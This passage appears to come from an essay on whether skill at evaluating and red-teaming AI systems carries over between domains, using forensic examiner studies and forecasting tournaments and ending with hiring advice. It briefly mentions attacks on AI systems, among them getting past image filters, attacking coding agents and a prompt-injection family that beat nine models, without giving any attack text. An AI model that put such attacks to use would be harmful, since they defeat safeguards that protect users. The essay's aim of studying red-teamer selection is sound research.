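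Growns and colleagues think a narrow range of scores may explain their correlation of −0.09. This fits the face and firearms specialists, whose scores in their own fields varied only about half as much as novices' scores. It fits the fingerprint examiners, who made up half the sample, less well because their fingerprint scores varied as much as the novices' did. However, the novices were so close to guessing that much of their variation was probably luck.

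Combining the three professions may have distorted the overall correlation more. Growns and colleagues standardised examiners' scores against the novices' scores. On that scale, fingerprint examiners were about 4.1 standard deviations ahead of novices in their own field and 0.7 ahead on average in the other two. Face examiners were only 0.8 ahead in their own field but 2.0 ahead in the others, mostly because novices did so badly at fingerprints. These differences between professions lower the overall correlation even if, within each profession, the best people in their own field are also the best outside it. Calculating the correlation separately for each profession would avoid this problem, but with only 13 face examiners the result would be very uncertain.

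The −0.09 is therefore poor evidence against transfer. In the same study, examiners' scores in fields outside their own had a correlation of 0.30 with their scores on the unfamiliar prints, which is somewhat more favourable to transfer. Growns and colleagues also cite research in which differences between fingerprint trainees before training predicted their later performance. An aptitude test could therefore help in choosing trainees, even if training accounts for most of the final difference between a specialist and a novice.

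### Specialists against generalists

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compared experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialties. The study ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. It collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

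Specialists did about as well as "dilettantes" (professionals forecasting outside their field), and both did better than undergraduates. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that people who were more accurate than others in their own field were also more accurate outside it. Menand, in *Everybody’s an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that forecasters reach "the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly".

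The study therefore favors looking for a general ability when choosing between individuals, though the undergraduates' results suggest that some knowledge is necessary. Part of that ability may just be caution. Tetlock's forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of change, specialists even more than dilettantes, and the more accurate ones were open-minded and hedged. Expecting things to stay as they are improves forecasts in almost any country, so this habit carries over easily. But it could be a handicap in red-teaming, where the job is to find unlikely failures.

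Knowledge probably also matters less in political forecasting than in most evaluation work. Political events are hard for anyone to predict, so a specialist's extra knowledge helps little. In fingerprint matching, by contrast, novices did barely better than guessing, while specialists were very accurate. Judging whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work seems closer to matching fingerprints than to forecasting politics, so a generalist who doesn't know the biology may be close to guessing.

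In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists and generalists on more technical subjects. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. If scores follow a normal curve, someone from the best group would be more accurate than someone from the worst group about 55 percent of the time. Educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant.

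The overall tie hides differences between subjects.

| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the actual results of four AI questions | – | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

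Experts came closer on AI and superforecasters came closer on these two climate technologies, though both groups were badly wrong on all of them. The AI row is weak evidence because all four of its questions depended on how fast AI would improve. Anyone who expected faster progress would have done better on all four, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

The tournament shows that good generalists can match specialists on average in fields where the generalists have no special training. This is useful for an institute that can't find enough specialists. But the superforecasters may have drawn on specialist knowledge, because the organisers had participants try to persuade one another, which exposed them to the experts' arguments. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. If a rule that uses no expertise does at least as well as both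 groups, expertise had little chance to make a difference on these questions.

More importantly for hiring, the tournament compared groups, so it doesn't show whether the best forecaster on climate was also the best on AI. Superforecasters and experts could be equally accurate either way. Testing that would mean scoring each person's accuracy separately on each subject and correlating the scores. With only 38 questions over several subjects, those scores would be too unreliable to settle much. Goldstein and colleagues, cited by Mellers and colleagues, also compared groups when they found that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30 percent on the same questions. Analysts usually specialise, and many may have been forecasting outside their own area.

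### What would count as evidence for AI evaluators

A convincing study would give the same people several kinds of evaluation work, with enough tasks in each to measure their skill reliably. The domains should differ in more than subject matter. They could include getting past image filters, attacking a coding agent, rating medical advice and checking a safety report for unsupported claims. Researchers would then correlate people's scores across domains and correct the correlations for measurement error.

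Such a study would be large. If each task takes an hour and has a reliability of 0.15, as in the invented trial used earlier, 12 tasks per domain give a combined reliability of 0.68, and testing four domains takes 48 hours per person. With 200 people, a true correlation of 0.60 between two skills would be estimated at between about 0.42 and 0.76. That would be precise enough to rule out both no transfer and complete transfer. The results would also replace the figures assumed in the invented trial, where general skill accounted for two-thirds of the skill in any one domain.

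Details of the study design could easily make skill appear to carry over between domains when it doesn't. If candidates take the tests for every domain on the same day, those who slept well will look generally talented, so the tests should be on different days. If candidates bring their own AI tools, whoever has the best tool may score highest in every domain. Raters who score several domains should also not see a candidate's earlier results.

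The largest public red-teaming records don't show how the same people perform across domains. Ganguli's crowdworkers all attacked chatbots in conversation, and users of the Crucible puzzles chose their own targets. The exercise linked to NIST came closer, since some of its top scorers went on to attack different systems, but its organisers didn't publish a comparison of individuals' results in the two rounds. Other researchers may have tested red-teamers or raters in several domains. Until an employer has results from such a test, it should treat transfer between very different kinds of evaluation as possible but unproven.

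People picked as the top tenth on 24 image-filter tasks average 1.58 standard deviations above other applicants in that skill. If its correlation with code-security skill is 0.9, they will average 1.42 standard deviations above other applicants at code security. This advantage falls to 0.95 if the correlation is 0.6, and to 0.47 if it is 0.3. At any of these correlations, Ana is a better choice than an untested applicant, but unless the correlation is high, a new trial would probably find somebody better.

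Employers reading a red-teamer's record could mistake an attack that works on many models for evidence of broad skill. In the contest described earlier, for example, one family of prompt injections beat nine models. This shows that the models share a weakness, probably because developers train them in similar ways. Anyone who copies the text of such an attack can get the same result without its author's skill.

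Suppose Ana writes one prompt that breaks nine chatbots, while Carla gets past an image filter, finds a hole in a coding agent and spots a false claim in a safety report. Ana has more successes, but only Carla has succeeded in more than one domain. If the institute treated each chatbot as a separate domain, skill would seem to carry over almost perfectly, because everyone who had the prompt would succeed on all nine and everyone else would fail. The institute can avoid this error by barring candidates from reusing an attack on a new target, or by blocking each successful attack and asking for another.
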